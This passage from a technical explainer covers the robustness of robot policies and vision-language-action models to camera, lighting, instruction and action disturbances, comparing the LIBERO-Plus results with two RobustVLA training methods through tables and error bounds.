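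Natural changes to an image are just as far outside the usual norm ball. If a camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white object can go from white to black, even though the scene is the same. Ezgi Korkmaz reported in 2023 that adversarially trained Atari agents were less robust than ordinarily trained ones to natural image changes, such as different brightness and contrast. Training against small perturbations can leave an agent less robust to changes that will occur in any camera's images.

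### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Most learn to imitate recorded demonstrations, and some then continue with reinforcement learning. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on simulated robot-arm tasks under seven kinds of disturbance, then trained one, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes.

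The table gives success rates in percent. The second column is the average over the ten models, which succeeded 91 percent of the time without a disturbance. The last two columns come from a larger set of 10,030 test tasks.

| Disturbance | Ten models, average | OpenVLA-OFT before | After varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 28 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
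| Image noise and blur | 51 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Objects added or moved | 61 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Lighting | 61 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Instruction reworded | 65 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | 68 | 91.0 | 93.9 |

Moving the camera reduced performance most on average, followed by changing the arm's starting pose. Only the first is an observation perturbation, because the second changes the arm's actual position. Some models also have a camera on the robot's wrist. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60 percent of tasks with the wrist view, while a version without it succeeded in 17 percent. A wrist camera can supply information that the main camera has lost, which a smoothness penalty cannot do.

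The high success rates with reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Ignoring instructions makes a model robust to changes in them, much as always moving forward made the Freeway agent robust to changes in the picture.

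Training on varied data nearly solved the camera problem without any search for a worst case, but the starting pose remained difficult even though the training data covered it. The same program generated the training and test disturbances, so the results don't show how the model would handle kinds of disturbance the program didn't include.

### Worst-case noise alongside varied data

Two groups have published methods called RobustVLA, and both use bounded perturbations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 disturbances to actions, observations, the environment and instructions. Their method uses PGD to find the most harmful change to each demonstrated action, up to 0.03, and trains the model on it. It also disturbs the model's inputs and trains the model to take the same actions as before.

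At each training step $n$, the second part selects the disturbance $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}.$$

Here $r_i$ measures how much the disturbance increases the model's error, $n_i$ is how often the program has chosen it, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight the rule gives to rarely chosen disturbances. The program then adds worst-case pixel noise of up to 8/255, again found by PGD.

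The next table shows the average published success rate within each group for $\pi_0$, the model that Guo and colleagues started from, and for several ways of training it.

| Disturbance | $\pi_0$ | Random input changes | Action part only | Input part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5) | 44 | 44 | 53 | 48 | 53 |
| Observations (6) | 63 | 70 | 62 | 87 | 90 |
| Environment (3) | 75 | 67 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
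| Instructions (3) | 81 | 69 | 80 | 77 | 88 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 76.6 |

Without a disturbance, success barely changed, from 96.0 to 95.5 percent. Success was most sensitive to action noise. Noise of 0.05 reduced $\pi_0$'s success to 52 percent, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. Bounded worst-case training on actions accounts for nearly all the improvement under action noise.

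Its value for observations is unclear because the experiments remove the input part only as a whole, which doesn't separate the effect of the pixel noise from that of the varied disturbances. None of the 17 tests is a gradient attack on the image. The experiments do show that variety alone isn't enough, because randomly chosen input changes slightly lowered the overall average. Fei and colleagues had more success with varied data, but they recorded new demonstrations in altered scenes, whereas the random changes here only disturbed the inputs of existing demonstrations.

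Guo and colleagues also tested an FR5 robot arm in the laboratory. They added a neon light and irrelevant objects, disturbed the motors' calibration and used spoken instructions with unusual word order, but applied the observation noise digitally, as in the simulator. With 25 demonstrations of one task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5 percent of disturbed trials, compared with 37.5 percent for $\pi_0$. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 95 and 65 percent. Like the trials on the Go2 and the Franka arm, these were controlled, so they don't show how often a deployed robot meets such disturbances.

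The other method comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, a different group from the one that developed SA-PPO. It continues training a VLA with reinforcement learning and penalises the Jacobian, which contains the rates at which the model's output changes with each input. The justification is a bound on how much reward the model loses compared with an expert:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] \le O\left(H L_r L_f^{H}\right)\left(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \lambda\,\epsilon_s\right).$$

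Here $H$ is the number of steps, $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how strongly a small change affects the reward and the next state, and $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the model's initial distance from the expert. The last term multiplies the largest observation error, $\epsilon_s$, by the largest sensitivity of the model's actions, $\lambda$. If errors can grow by 10 percent per step, $L_f^H$ is about 13,800 after 100 steps. Like Theorem 5, the bound gives a reason to reduce sensitivity but is too loose to predict the loss.

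The bound covers every error up to $\epsilon_s$, but training uses random noise and never searches for the worst observation. The penalty also measures sensitivity only at the observations the model receives. A policy can be insensitive at one of these observations and still change sharply a short distance away, within $\epsilon_s$. SA-PPO searches the whole box to find such changes.
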